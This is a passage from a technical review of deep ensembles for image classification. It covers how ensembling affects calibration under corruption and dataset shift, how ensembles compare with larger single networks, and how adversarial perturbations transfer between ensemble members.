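Suppose d is 4 on every clean image and the network is right 88 per cent of the time. Without a correction (T = 1), its confidence is 0.98. Setting T to 2 lowers this to 0.88, which matches the accuracy. Now suppose blur reduces d to 3 and accuracy to 60 per cent. The corrected confidence is 0.82, which is 22 percentage points too high. Matching the new accuracy would take a T of about 7.4, and no one could have worked out that value from the clean images. The correction still helps a little, since the uncorrected confidence would have been 0.95.

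Averaging has no such constant. Its effect depends on how the members respond to each image. Take overconfidence to mean average confidence minus accuracy. Then, by simple rearrangement:

ensemble's overconfidence = members' average overconfidence − drop in confidence − gain in accuracy

Here the drop in confidence is the members' average confidence minus the ensemble's, and the gain in accuracy is the ensemble's accuracy minus the members' average. The drop can't be negative, because the highest class probability after averaging the members' predictions is never more than the average of their highest probabilities. It is zero on any image where all members favour the same class.

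Suppose an ensemble has five members, and each assigns "cat" a probability of 0.95 on a clear photograph of a cat. The ensemble averages these probabilities, so its confidence is also 0.95. On a blurred version, three members still assign "cat" 0.95, but the other two assign "dog" 0.95 and "cat" 0.05. The ensemble's confidence in "cat" drops to 0.59, even though each member is still 0.95 confident in its own prediction.

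Ensemble members disagree more often as images degrade because the training data constrain their outputs less on such images. All the members have learned to label clean photographs correctly, but many different networks can do that and still give different outputs on an image unlike any in the training set.

Ensembling improves accuracy less than it improves calibration. *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (Sakai, Tsuge and Hasegawa, 2025) reports results for an ensemble of ten independently trained networks on CIFAR-10-C. A single network's accuracy fell from 89.7 per cent on clean images to 53.5 per cent at the highest severity. The ensemble was 1.9 percentage points more accurate on clean images and 2.5 to 3.0 points more accurate at each severity level. In the 2019 comparison, the ensemble's ECE at the 75th percentile on CIFAR-10 was 0.18 below the single network's. The two papers used different networks,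 but if the gain in accuracy was similar, most of the reduction in ECE must have come from lower confidence.

Even so, an ensemble's confidence usually falls too little. To keep the ensemble calibrated, averaging would have to lower confidence by an amount that grows as fast as the members' overconfidence. Suppose heavy blur leaves the members with an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 55 per cent, and that averaging lowers confidence to 0.70 and raises accuracy to 58 per cent. Overconfidence shrinks from 30 points to 12, so the ensemble is much better calibrated than its members but still badly miscalibrated. Images on which all members confidently make the same mistake add to the remaining overconfidence, since averaging changes neither the prediction nor the confidence. In the 2019 results, the ensemble's ECE on CIFAR-10 more than tripled between the 25th and 75th percentiles,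 from 0.031 to 0.110.

### Natural shifts, and calibrating before or after averaging

Artificial noise and blur are only substitutes for the changes in images that occur in deployment. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied such real changes in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight classification tasks and tested them on data that included mammograms from other scanners, chest X-rays from another hospital, tissue slides with different staining and wildlife photographs from new locations. They trained some models from random weights, using six architectures, and fine-tuned others from large pretrained image models such as CLIP and DINOv2.

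The researchers built ensembles by drawing three models at random from each pool. Under shift, the ensembles had lower calibration error than their members did on average, whichever calibration method was used. The improvement was even clearer in the Brier score, partly because accuracy also rose. This supports the 2019 finding with far more realistic data. But the members of these ensembles can differ in architecture as well as in their random start, so they may disagree more often than the members of a deep ensemble in the strict sense.

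Roschewitz and colleagues also compared applying temperature scaling before and after averaging the members' probabilities. Scaling before averaging fits a separate T for each member, while scaling afterwards fits a single T for the ensemble. Scaling before averaging consistently gave lower ECE on shifted images, but scaling afterwards gave lower ECE on familiar images for five of the eight tasks.

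The equation above suggests why. If every member is calibrated on familiar images, averaging lowers confidence and raises accuracy, which makes the ensemble slightly underconfident on those images. Fitting T after averaging removes this underconfidence. On shifted images, confidence tends to exceed accuracy, and the underconfidence would have offset part of that gap. The choice therefore depends on whether calibration matters more on familiar or shifted images. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend scaling the members before averaging if calibration under shift matters most.

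A third result fits the same explanation. The researchers added texture photographs unrelated to any of the tasks to the images used for fitting T. They labelled each photograph as equally likely to belong to every class, which pushes the fitted correction towards lower confidence. This improved the calibration of single models on shifted images, but it often made ensembles worse calibrated on both familiar and shifted images, probably because averaging had already lowered their confidence.

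### Members that share one pretrained network

Training several large models takes a lot of compute. It takes less to keep one pretrained network fixed and train several small final layers on its output, each from a different random start. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on satellite and aerial images in *Beyond Accuracy*. They trained a linear layer to classify scenes on top of each of 16 fixed image encoders (networks that turn an image into a vector of numbers), eight of them pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery. For 15 of the encoders, they also built an ensemble of five linear layers. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels.

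Cloud corruption reduced mean accuracy from 84 per cent on clean images to 34 per cent at severity 3 and 15 per cent at severity 5, and almost every model became more overconfident. The following ECE values are averages of the published results for the 15 encoders.

| Cloud severity | One linear layer | With temperature scaling | Ensemble of five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
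| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The ensembles improved calibration only slightly and unevenly. At severity 5, their ECE was higher than the single layer's for six of the 15 encoders, and three encoders accounted for about nine-tenths of the net improvement. The small average gain may not be due to ensembling alone, because Lehmann and colleagues trained the ensemble's layers and the single layer with different optimisation methods.

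The design of these ensembles limits how far the members can split. The shared encoder turns an image into a vector z, and member m computes its probabilities from that vector:

p_m = softmax(W_m z + b_m)

Only the weights W_m and b_m differ between members, so cloud changes z in the same way for all five. If it moves the vector of a forest image to where the vectors of clean lake images lie, every member will probably predict "lake", because all of them were trained on the same vectors. In an ensemble of fully separate networks, each member has its own encoder, so the same cloud can move the five vectors in different directions.

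Training a linear layer is a convex problem, and the usual penalty on large weights gives it a single best solution. Random starts therefore no longer make the members differ as they did in the 2017 recipe. Any remaining differences between the layers come mostly from stopping before the optimum or from the random order of the training examples.

The encoder can also hide the corruption. Lehmann and colleagues compared the arrangement of the vectors for clean and corrupted images, using a similarity score that is 1 when the arrangement is unchanged. Between severities 1 and 5, the mean score fell from 0.93 to 0.71 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery, and from 0.83 to 0.40 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Yet the satellite encoders were more overconfident under corruption. One possible explanation is that their vectors change too little for the final layer to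 lower its confidence, in which case adding more final layers would not help. This evidence is only a correlation, and it has an exception in the satellite encoder Panopticon, whose vectors changed little but which was the least overconfident encoder by one of the paper's measures.

Sharing a training history has a milder effect than sharing a fixed encoder. Sakai and colleagues trained one network, made ten copies, added random noise to each copy's weights and trained the copies further. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the copies kept about nine-tenths of a standard ensemble's accuracy gain but only about a quarter of its improvement in ECE. ECE was 0.038 for a single network, 0.021 for ten independent networks and 0.033 or 0.034 for the copies, depending on the type of noise. On CIFAR-100, the independent networks had a slightly higher ECE than a single network (0.058 against 0.053), and the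 copies had a higher one still.

Pretraining does not in itself prevent good calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned ensembles from four or five different pretrained models, and these were much better calibrated than the ensembles trained from scratch.

### Recent models start out underconfident

The explanation so far assumes that ensemble members are calibrated or overconfident on clean images, but the newer pretrained classifiers in *Beyond Overconfidence* (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) are underconfident. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2 per cent against 81.8 per cent) but less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038).

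Corruption tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy. In the older models, this made ECE rise with each severity level on ImageNet-C. In the newer ones, ECE fell because the added confidence offset part of their initial underconfidence. A falling ECE under corruption therefore does not prove that a model's uncertainty estimate responds well to damaged images.

Temperature scaling upsets this balance. When fitted on clean images, it raises the confidence of an underconfident model, and for ConvNeXt it cut ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. Under severe corruption, the extra confidence made calibration worse. Temperature scaling increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. Older, overconfident networks need their confidence lowered instead, but the correction fails for them for the same reason, because clean images contain no information about how confidence and accuracy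 will diverge under corruption.

*Beyond Overconfidence* covers only single networks, but the equation for averaging predicts that combining underconfident members would worsen calibration on clean images and start to help only when corruption had made the members overconfident. The size of the benefit found in 2019 may therefore differ for ensembles of these newer models. The new pattern disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions, and calibration error rose with classification error under corruption, as it had in older networks. They suggest that the behaviour on ImageNet comes from pretraining on vast amounts of similar images and not from the architecture.

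### What happens at mild severity

The best-known results, including the large reductions in ECE from 2019, come from severely corrupted images. When corruption is mild, the ensemble's members are only slightly overconfident, so averaging has little to correct. At the 25th percentile on CIFAR-10, the ensemble's ECE was 0.031, higher than the 0.022 of a single network with temperature scaling. On ImageNet the ensemble's ECE was lower, but only by 0.009. For slightly noisy photographs, one temperature-scaled network may therefore be about as well calibrated as an ensemble of ten. The ensemble's better Brier score at this level (0.165 against 0.227 on CIFAR-10) must then come mainly from more accurate and better separated predictions.

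Even the lowest severity in these benchmarks is more than a tiny change. In the experiments by Sakai and colleagues, the lowest severity of CIFAR-10-C reduced the single network's accuracy from 89.7 to 81.4 per cent. In the satellite tests, the lightest cloud covered about a fifth of the pixels. Severity levels are also hard to compare across data sets. At the lowest level of sensor noise, the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery had a mean ECE of 0.03 on the two sets of ordinary colour images and 0.29 over all four sets, which implies a mean of about 0.55 on the other two.

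A benchmark's severity level sets the strength of a blur or a cloud but doesn't limit the change to any one pixel, so it is not a perturbation budget. The mildest test in these studies was motion blur over three neighbouring pixels. Lehmann and colleagues found that this blur raised mean ECE from 0.034 to 0.05 for the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery and left it at about 0.04 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

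## Whether the gain comes from ensembling or from a better model

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one of its members and is usually more accurate. Comparing the two therefore can't show whether the better uncertainty estimates come from having several networks or from a better model. Ovadia and colleagues checked this only in passing, when they doubled the number of filters in their single network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues made it the main question of *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* and concluded that a larger single network can provide the same benefits.

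### Matching an ensemble with a larger network

Abe and colleagues used ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five training runs of each, and formed ensembles from four or five of the runs. They added more than 200 networks trained by other researchers. Their shifted test sets included CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which contain new photographs collected by the original procedures, and CINIC-10, which has CIFAR-10's ten classes but uses images from ImageNet. The experiments do not cover classes that were absent from the training data.

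The closest match was between an averaged ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and one WideResNet-18-4, a wider network of a similar design. The ensemble classified 94.26 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly and the wide network 94.28 per cent. On CIFAR-10.1, their accuracies were 86.10 and 86.26 per cent. Their Brier scores also matched, at about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1.

The ensemble and the wide network could have equal average scores but improve on different images. Abe and colleagues measured how much each improved on the Brier score of a single ResNet-18 for every image. The gains had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Some correlation is inevitable because both calculations start from the same ResNet-18 score. As a control, they repeated the comparison with pairs of equally good ensembles and pairs of equally good single networks, and found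 no significant difference in the pattern.

They also looked for an advantage across many more models. Among single networks, accuracy on the original test set largely predicts accuracy on a shifted one, so a plot of one against the other is close to a line. An ensemble further along that line is a better model, but it has extra robustness only if it lies above the line. The ensembles followed the same line as the single networks, as they did for NLL and Brier score. Ensembles that mixed different architectures did no better.

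Calibration is harder to test in this way, because a network's ECE on the original images barely predicts its ECE on shifted ones. Abe and colleagues used a related measure, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root. On CINIC-10, ensembles were no better calibrated than single networks that had similar calibration on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet evidence is weaker, because calibration on the original images explained only about 11 per cent of the variation in calibration on shifted ones, leaving hardly any trend to compare the ensembles with. On CIFAR-10.1, however, the ensembles had somewhat lower ECE than their results on the original images would suggest.

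Abe and colleagues show that a larger network can match an ensemble. But a single network with low ECE on clean or mildly corrupted images can become less well calibrated as the corruption gets stronger, as the temperature-scaled network did in the 2019 comparison.

### Whether disagreement adds information

Ensemble members disagree more on shifted images, and researchers have often taken this as the reason ensembles give better uncertainty estimates. Abe and colleagues tested this by splitting the ensemble's uncertainty into the members' average uncertainty and their disagreement, using the variance version given earlier. They then compared the disagreement on original and shifted images with the same average uncertainty. If disagreement were a separate sign of shift, it should be higher on the shifted images.

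In the main examples, the difference was about 1 per cent. Most other combinations of network and test set also showed small or statistically insignificant differences. The exceptions came mainly from artificial corruptions, such as the most severe Gaussian noise with one architecture. Individual members were less certain on shifted images, and their disagreement rose about as much as it does on original images when they are equally uncertain.

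This makes disagreement a poor sign of shift for anyone who already knows the members' average uncertainty. But the experiment does not show whether disagreement helps separate correct predictions from errors, which matters more to a system that refers doubtful cases to a person. Knowing the members' average uncertainty also requires several networks, since one network gives only a noisy estimate.

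In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) reached a similar conclusion for images from unseen classes, using data sets of ImageNet's scale. On some data sets, detecting these images by mutual information, the entropy-based measure of disagreement, gave a false-positive rate 30 to 40 per cent worse than using a single network's entropy. Ensembles could still detect them better than single networks, but the best results came from averaging a detection score over the members. Xia and Bouganis explain this gain as the ordinary benefit of combining several classifiers, since detection is itself a classification task.

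Disagreement does have an exact meaning, which follows from the definition of the Brier score (here summed over the classes):

members' average Brier score − ensemble's Brier score = Σ_k variance of p_k across members

In the earlier example, three members give the first class a probability of 0.98 and two give it 0.03. The variance is 0.217 for each of the two classes, so the ensemble's Brier score is 0.43 better than its members' average score, whichever class is correct. Disagreement on an image, measured as the sum of these variances, therefore equals the improvement from averaging. Since the wider network improved on much the same images, Abe and colleagues concluded that disagreement estimates how much a larger model would help. They advise caution in using it to measure how much uncertainty more training data would resolve.

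Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) proved a version of this in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* for simplified networks, in which the hidden layer keeps its random starting values and only the final layer is trained. If each network has more hidden features than there are training examples, and training doesn't penalize large weights, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide network.

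The finite case follows from splitting the expected squared error into the error of the average predictor and the variance around it. An ensemble of M networks, each with D features, has the same average predictor as one network with M × D features. Averaging M independent networks divides the variance by M, and making one network M times wider reduces it by roughly the same factor. The variance between members is the expected squared distance between a member's prediction and that of the infinitely wide network. Dern and colleagues show that this variance matches a Bayesian measure of uncertainty only under special assumptions about the features. Their theorem covers regression with simplified networks, so it supports the findings on image classifiers but does not prove them.

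### What an ensemble still offers

Abe and colleagues themselves recommend ensembling as a dependable way to improve a network, because it can be hard to train a single network that performs as well. Dern and colleagues describe the wide network that Abe and colleagues matched to an ensemble as four times as wide as a ResNet-18. This would give it about 16 times as many weights, because the number of weights between two layers depends on the width of both. The ensemble has only four times as many weights as one ResNet-18, so it may need fewer resources for the same accuracy.

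The strongest reply comes from language models trained on limited text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues fixed the training data at 200 million tokens (word fragments) and compared two ways of using more computing power: enlarging a single network, or training more networks of 300 million weights each and averaging their logits. They extrapolated that the single network's loss would never fall below 3.43, however large the network became, while the ensemble's limit was 3.34. Three members were enough to bring the ensemble's loss below 3.43.

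This result goes against the idea that a larger network can always replace an ensemble. The difference may arise because Kim and colleagues needed a penalty on large weights more than 30 times the usual strength, whereas the theorem by Dern and colleagues assumes little or no penalty. Kim and colleagues also trained one network of 300 million weights to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement. A single network can apparently represent most of what the ensemble has learned, even if ordinary training does not find that solution. The experiments measured loss and benchmark performance, so they don't show whether the ensemble was also better calibrated.

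Kim and colleagues got their lowest estimated loss by increasing both the number of members and their size. For image classifiers, *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), a follow-up led by Abe, compared more than 1,000 ensembles and found that larger members helped far more than a wider variety of architectures and training methods, even though larger members often disagreed less.

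*Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that training or running several large pretrained models can require a prohibitive amount of computation, and that members fine-tuned from the same model tend to be too similar to help much. Substitutes that need less computation may lose the benefit of ensembling altogether. BatchEnsemble, for example, gives each member only a small modification of one shared network. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, found that it performed much like a single network in accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar images, and worse than a true deep ensemble. In a controlled test on MNIST, its members were nearly identical.

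### Why averaging lowers confidence

The previous section relied on the fact that an ensemble's confidence is never higher than its members' average. To see why, let k* be the class that the ensemble predicts. The ensemble's confidence is the average of the probabilities that its members give to k*, and no member can give k* more than it gives to its own favourite class:

ensemble's confidence = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(k*) ≤ (1/M) Σ_m max_k p_m(k)

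The right-hand side is the members' average confidence. Lowering confidence helps if the members are overconfident, but it can make an ensemble of calibrated members underconfident.

Three perfectly calibrated members can form an underconfident ensemble. Suppose each member chooses between two equally common classes, is always 80 per cent confident, and is right 80 per cent of the time whichever class is correct. Suppose also that their errors are independent. All three agree on 52 per cent of inputs (0.8³ + 0.2³), and the ensemble's confidence on these is 80 per cent. On the other 48 per cent, two members outvote the third, and the confidence is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 60 per cent. The mean confidence is 0.52 × 0.8 + 0.48 × 0.6 = 70.4 per cent. The majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6 per cent, so the ensemble is underconfident by 19.2 percentage points.

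This is because averaging leaves out the extra evidence that agreement provides. When three independent members agree, each with a confidence of 0.8, they are right 98.5 per cent of the time, but their average confidence is still 0.8.

Real networks make many of the same errors because they learn from the same data, which makes the effect smaller. The table below shows the case where all three members give identical outputs on half of the inputs and err independently on the rest. It also includes members that are 95 per cent confident but still only 80 per cent accurate.

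| Members' confidence | Errors | Ensemble's accuracy | Ensemble's mean confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Independent | 89.6% | 70.4% | Underconfident by 19.2 points |
| 80% | Half shared | 84.8% | 75.2% | Underconfident by 9.6 points |
| 95% | Independent | 89.6% | 80.6% | Underconfident by 9.0 points |
| 95% | Half shared | 84.8% | 87.8% | Overconfident by 3.0 points |

Averaging improves calibration in both cases where the members start out overconfident by 15 points, though in one of them it overshoots.

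Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, proved a more general result for two classes. They took the average squared error of the predicted probability p and subtracted the average of p(1 − p), which is large for unsure predictions. The difference is zero for a calibrated model and negative for one that is too unsure on average. They showed that averaging the members' predictions lowers this difference by twice the variance between members. An ensemble of calibrated members is therefore calibrated only if the members all make the same predictions.

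### Mixup, and when to correct the temperature

Rahaman and Thiery tested this on networks trained with mixup, a common technique that blends pairs of training images and their labels. A blend of 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog, for instance, has the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Mixup tends to make networks less confident, and enough of it can make them underconfident on unblended images.

When trained on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a single network had an ECE of 20.7 per cent without mixup and 7.0 per cent with it. Averaging 30 networks trained with mixup nearly doubled the latter figure, to 13.9 per cent, even though it raised accuracy from 66.5 to 70.7 per cent and improved the Brier score. A similar ensemble of only four networks already had an ECE of 12.4 per cent.

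Ensembling networks trained with mixup also worsened calibration on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, ECE was 6.6 per cent for single networks and 15.1 per cent for their ensemble. The benefit of ensembling that Ovadia and colleagues found under corruption therefore also depends on how the members were trained. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) independently reports that mixup and ensembling together make predictions more underconfident than either does alone, and proposes a modified form of mixup.

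Rahaman and Thiery's remedy is to average the members' predictions and then fit a single temperature to the average. On the noisy images, this reduced the ensemble's ECE to 1.7 per cent. They also tried it on the full CIFAR-100 training set without mixup.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8 | 9.8 | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these networks | 78.4 | 5.9 | 0.78 |
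| Single networks with temperature scaling | 70.8 | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4 | 13.2 | 0.86 |
| Ensemble scaled after averaging | 78.4 | 3.4 | 0.77 |

In the top two rows, ensembling improves calibration, as is commonly found. The members' average overconfidence could not have exceeded their ECE of 9.8 points. Because ensembling also raised accuracy by 7.6 points, the ensemble can have been overconfident by at most 2.2 points on average, so its ECE of 5.9 points must include some underconfidence. When the members were already nearly calibrated, averaging their predictions made ECE six times as large but still improved NLL.

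Fitting the temperature after averaging the members works because it lets each member stay slightly overconfident, so that the confidence of their average is about right. This order works well on images like those used to fit the temperature, but Roschewitz and colleagues found that the opposite order works better under shift.

Other training choices raise the same problem. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) examines weight decay (a penalty on large weights), temperature and early stopping, and points out that the best settings for one network need not be the best for an ensemble. Kim and colleagues, for example, found that their ensembles did better in the limit of many members when each member trained longer and with less weight decay than was best for a single network. This lowered the estimated limit from 3.34 to 3.27.

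### Testing every weighted average of the members

When the plain average of an ensemble's members is poorly calibrated, a different weighting of them might still be calibrated. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (Mortier, Bengs and colleagues, 2022) introduces a statistical test for this. It defines a set of classifiers as calibrated if at least one weighted average of its members is calibrated, using the same weights for all inputs.

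The test searches for the weights that give the lowest calibration error on held-out data. It then simulates labels from randomly chosen weighted averages to estimate how large the error would be by chance if one of those averages were correct. If the lowest error found is larger than chance would explain, the test rejects the set.

Mortier and colleagues applied the test to ten ensembles of ten networks each, one ensemble for each combination of data set and architecture. They conclude that such ensembles are often not well calibrated, but the result depends on the kind of calibration. The test rejected only one of the ten ensembles when just the confidence in the predicted class had to be calibrated, but it rejected six under the stricter requirement that the probabilities of all the classes be calibrated.

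An ensemble can pass the test for confidence even when its ordinary, equally weighted average is poorly calibrated. An ensemble of small MobileNetV2 networks on CIFAR-10 passed, but its equally weighted average had an ECE of 0.168, with an accuracy of 83.3 per cent. The best weights calibrated the ensemble, reducing ECE to 0.015, but they also lowered accuracy to 76.4 per cent, below the 78.0 per cent of a single network.

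In the published results, the ordinary average had a lower ECE than a single network in six of the ten cases. These included all five cases where the single network's ECE was above 0.06, but only one of the other five. This is the pattern one would expect if averaging mainly corrects overconfidence, although ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

*A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) criticises the requirement that one weighting of the ensemble members suit every input, since different members may be right on different inputs. It proposes a test without this requirement that controls false rejections better and detects more real failures, so the counts from 2022 are provisional.

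### When ensembles are better calibrated

Ensembles are most clearly better calibrated than single models when the single model is an overconfident member of the ensemble. According to the equation for overconfidence in the previous section, averaging brings mean confidence closer to accuracy only if the members' overconfidence is more than half the sum of the drop in confidence and the gain in accuracy. In the example with 95 per cent confidence and independent errors, that sum is 24 points, so averaging improves calibration if members are overconfident by 15 points but worsens it if they are overconfident by less than 12.

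Older networks trained in the standard way on clean images often met this condition, and severe corruption makes it easier to meet. Mixup, temperature scaling of the members and underconfident pretrained models make it harder to meet. Fitting a temperature after averaging largely removes the problem on familiar data.

Averaging cannot supply all of the uncertainty, so the members also have to express some of it themselves. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports that 90 per cent intervals from ensembles of five networks contained only 34 to 84 per cent of the true values. Those networks had trained on squared error, which had already given far too narrow intervals in the 2017 experiments. The result is therefore evidence against training on squared error more than against ensembles whose members learn a variance.

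Equal accuracy does not guarantee equal calibration either. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) compared two kinds of ensemble for outlining structures in medical images. In one, every member trained on all the data, while in the other, each trained on a different subset, as in cross-validation. Their accuracy was similar, but the ensembles trained on all the data were consistently better calibrated and better at detecting failures. The paper did not compare them with a larger single network of equal accuracy. Abe and colleagues made that comparison on images and found no consistent advantage for the ensemble, so the main reasons to choose an ensemble over a well-chosen larger network are cost, convenience and limited training data.

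## Why separately trained networks respond alike to a small perturbation

The benefits of ensembling described so far were measured on clean images and on images corrupted without using the model. An attacker instead looks for the change that most alters the ensemble's confidence. How much averaging helps against such a change depends on whether it moves all the members' predictions in the same direction.

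### How far a small change can move confidence

The earlier formulas for the loss also apply to confidence. If g is now the gradient of the ensemble's confidence, a perturbation within budget ε can shift the confidence by up to about ε Σ|g_i|, while random noise of the same size typically shifts it by ε √(Σ g_i²). For a 32 by 32 colour image, the worst case is about 55 times the effect of noise if all 3,072 entries of g have the same size. It would be about 18 times the effect of noise if only a tenth of the entries were nonzero and those were equal in size.

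An attacker needs the confidence to be only slightly sensitive to each pixel. With a budget of 8/255, gradient entries with an average absolute value of 0.0052 are enough to lower the confidence by 50 percentage points. At that rate, changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 would move the confidence by about half a percentage point. If the entries are equal in size, random noise of ±8/255 on every value would typically move it by 0.9 points.

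### What averaging removes

An ensemble averages its members' probabilities, so the gradient of its probability for the predicted class is the average of the members' gradients for that class. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) works through the simplest case, linear classifiers with two classes, where the ensemble's weight vector is the mean of the members' weight vectors.

Suppose the members' gradients all have the same length and every pair has the same cosine ρ, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The squared length of the average then contains M terms that pair a member with itself and M(M − 1) terms that pair it with another member, each of these smaller by the factor ρ. Dividing by M² and taking the root gives

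ensemble's gradient length / member's gradient length = √(1/M + (1 − 1/M)ρ)

| Cosine ρ | 5 members | 10 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

When ρ is 0.3, an ensemble of five members is a third less sensitive than a single member, so an attacker needs a perturbation about 1.5 times as large for the same effect. Adding more members never reduces the sensitivity below √ρ, or 0.55, times that of a single member. At ρ = 0 there is no such limit, but reducing the sensitivity to a tenth takes 100 members.

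Ensemble members share a weakness even when their gradients are at right angles. A step along the sum of five such gradients affects all five members, each 45 per cent as much as a step of the same length along its own gradient.

The formula gives the Euclidean length of the averaged gradient, so it applies directly to random noise. The worst case depends on the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, which shrinks by the same factor only if the averaged gradient is spread over the pixels much as the members' gradients are. If each member relied on a separate set of pixels, all the cosines would be zero, but an attacker could change every member's pixels by the full ε at the same time, and averaging would give no protection. Usually, averaging shrinks the worst case and the effect of noise by similar factors, so the large gap between them remains.

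### Where the linear approximation fails

The calculation assumes that the gradient stays constant throughout the perturbation, which is a poor assumption for very confident predictions. With two classes, a member's confidence p changes by p(1 − p) per unit change in the difference between its logits. If that difference is 6.9, p is 0.999 and the rate is about 0.001. A perturbation that reduces the difference to zero lowers the confidence to 0.5, a drop of about 50 percentage points, whereas the linear estimate of the drop is only 0.7 points.

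The same flattening gives members gradients of different lengths. At equal logit sensitivity, a member with a confidence of 0.7 has a gradient about 210 times as long as one with a confidence of 0.999, so it almost entirely determines the direction of the ensemble's gradient. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, call this "gradient domination". The resulting perturbation may fool only one member, which makes the ensemble look more robust than it is. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (2022) similarly warns that an attack on an average can succeed by greatly changing one network's output. However, when an ensemble of five averages probabilities, one member can shift the result by at most 20 percentage points, so a large change in confidence requires changing the outputs of several members.

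Ravikumar and colleagues take the sign of each member's gradient before averaging, so that every member has equal weight at each pixel. At small perturbation budgets, this attack did much better than the usual averaging of gradients, but the difference had nearly disappeared by a budget of about 0.03.

The loss gradient also changes direction as the image changes. *TRS* (2021) describes this with a constant β, the most the gradient can change per unit of distance. A linear approximation of the loss is then off by at most β/2 times the squared length of the perturbation. A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values has a Euclidean length of 1.74, so unless β is small, the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to how the loss behaves that far away. Strong attacks therefore recompute the gradient after every small step.

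### How closely trained networks align

In *Deep Ensemble Robustness by Adaptive Sampling in Dropout-Based Simultaneous Training*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained three ResNet-18 networks independently on CIFAR-10 and measured how closely their loss gradients aligned. For each of 2,000 test images, they added up the cosines between the three pairs of gradients. The median sum was 0.606, or 0.20 per pair, and the middle half of the images ranged from 0.13 to 0.31 per pair. When the networks predict the true class, the gradients of their confidence have the same cosines, because the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to the true class, and its gradient is a negative multiple of the gradient of p.

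A cosine of 0.20 is about ten times the typical value for two random directions among 3,072 input values, which is about 0.02. According to the formula, at this cosine an ensemble of five has 60 per cent of a single member's sensitivity, and an infinitely large ensemble has 45 per cent.

Alignment can be much weaker between other groups of models. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports an average cosine of 0.185 among the substitute models used to compute a standard attack, but only 0.024 between those models and the unseen test models. The measurement by Wu and colleagues is more relevant to deep ensembles, whose members share an architecture and a training set.

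A more direct test is to perturb an image to fool one network and check whether it also fools another. Ravikumar and colleagues did this with ten networks that differed only in their random seed, using each as the source of perturbations for the other nine. They measured what share of the perturbations that fooled the source also fooled the other network, counting only images that both had classified correctly before the perturbation. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained with SGD or Adam.

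| Attack | Length (SGD) | Transferred (SGD) | Length (Adam) | Transferred (Adam) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, barely over the boundary | 0.18 | 3.9% | 0.14 | 3.1% |
| DeepFool, barely over the boundary | 0.41 | 5.5% | 0.28 | 3.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner, confident error required | 0.99 | 82.9% | 0.27 | 25.1% |
| 40 gradient steps, budget 8/255 | 1.41 | 89.9% | 1.43 | 98.2% |

An attack that stops as soon as it fools the source network exploits details of that network, so its perturbations almost never fool other networks. The 40-step attack uses its whole budget and fools about nine in ten of the other networks, or nearly all of them when it uses the Adam optimizer. A perturbation that fools so many separate networks will usually fool an ensemble of them.

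The length of the perturbations can help explain why the transfer rate is high even though the cosine is only 0.20. At that cosine, a step computed for one network has about a fifth of its effect on another, so it needs to be about five times as long as the shortest successful perturbation to transfer. With SGD, the 40-step perturbations were about eight times as long as the shortest ones, though this is a rough comparison between two separate sets of networks. Length is also not the only factor. With Adam, the Carlini–Wagner attack transferred far more often than DeepFool at almost the same length, probably because it aimed for confident errors.

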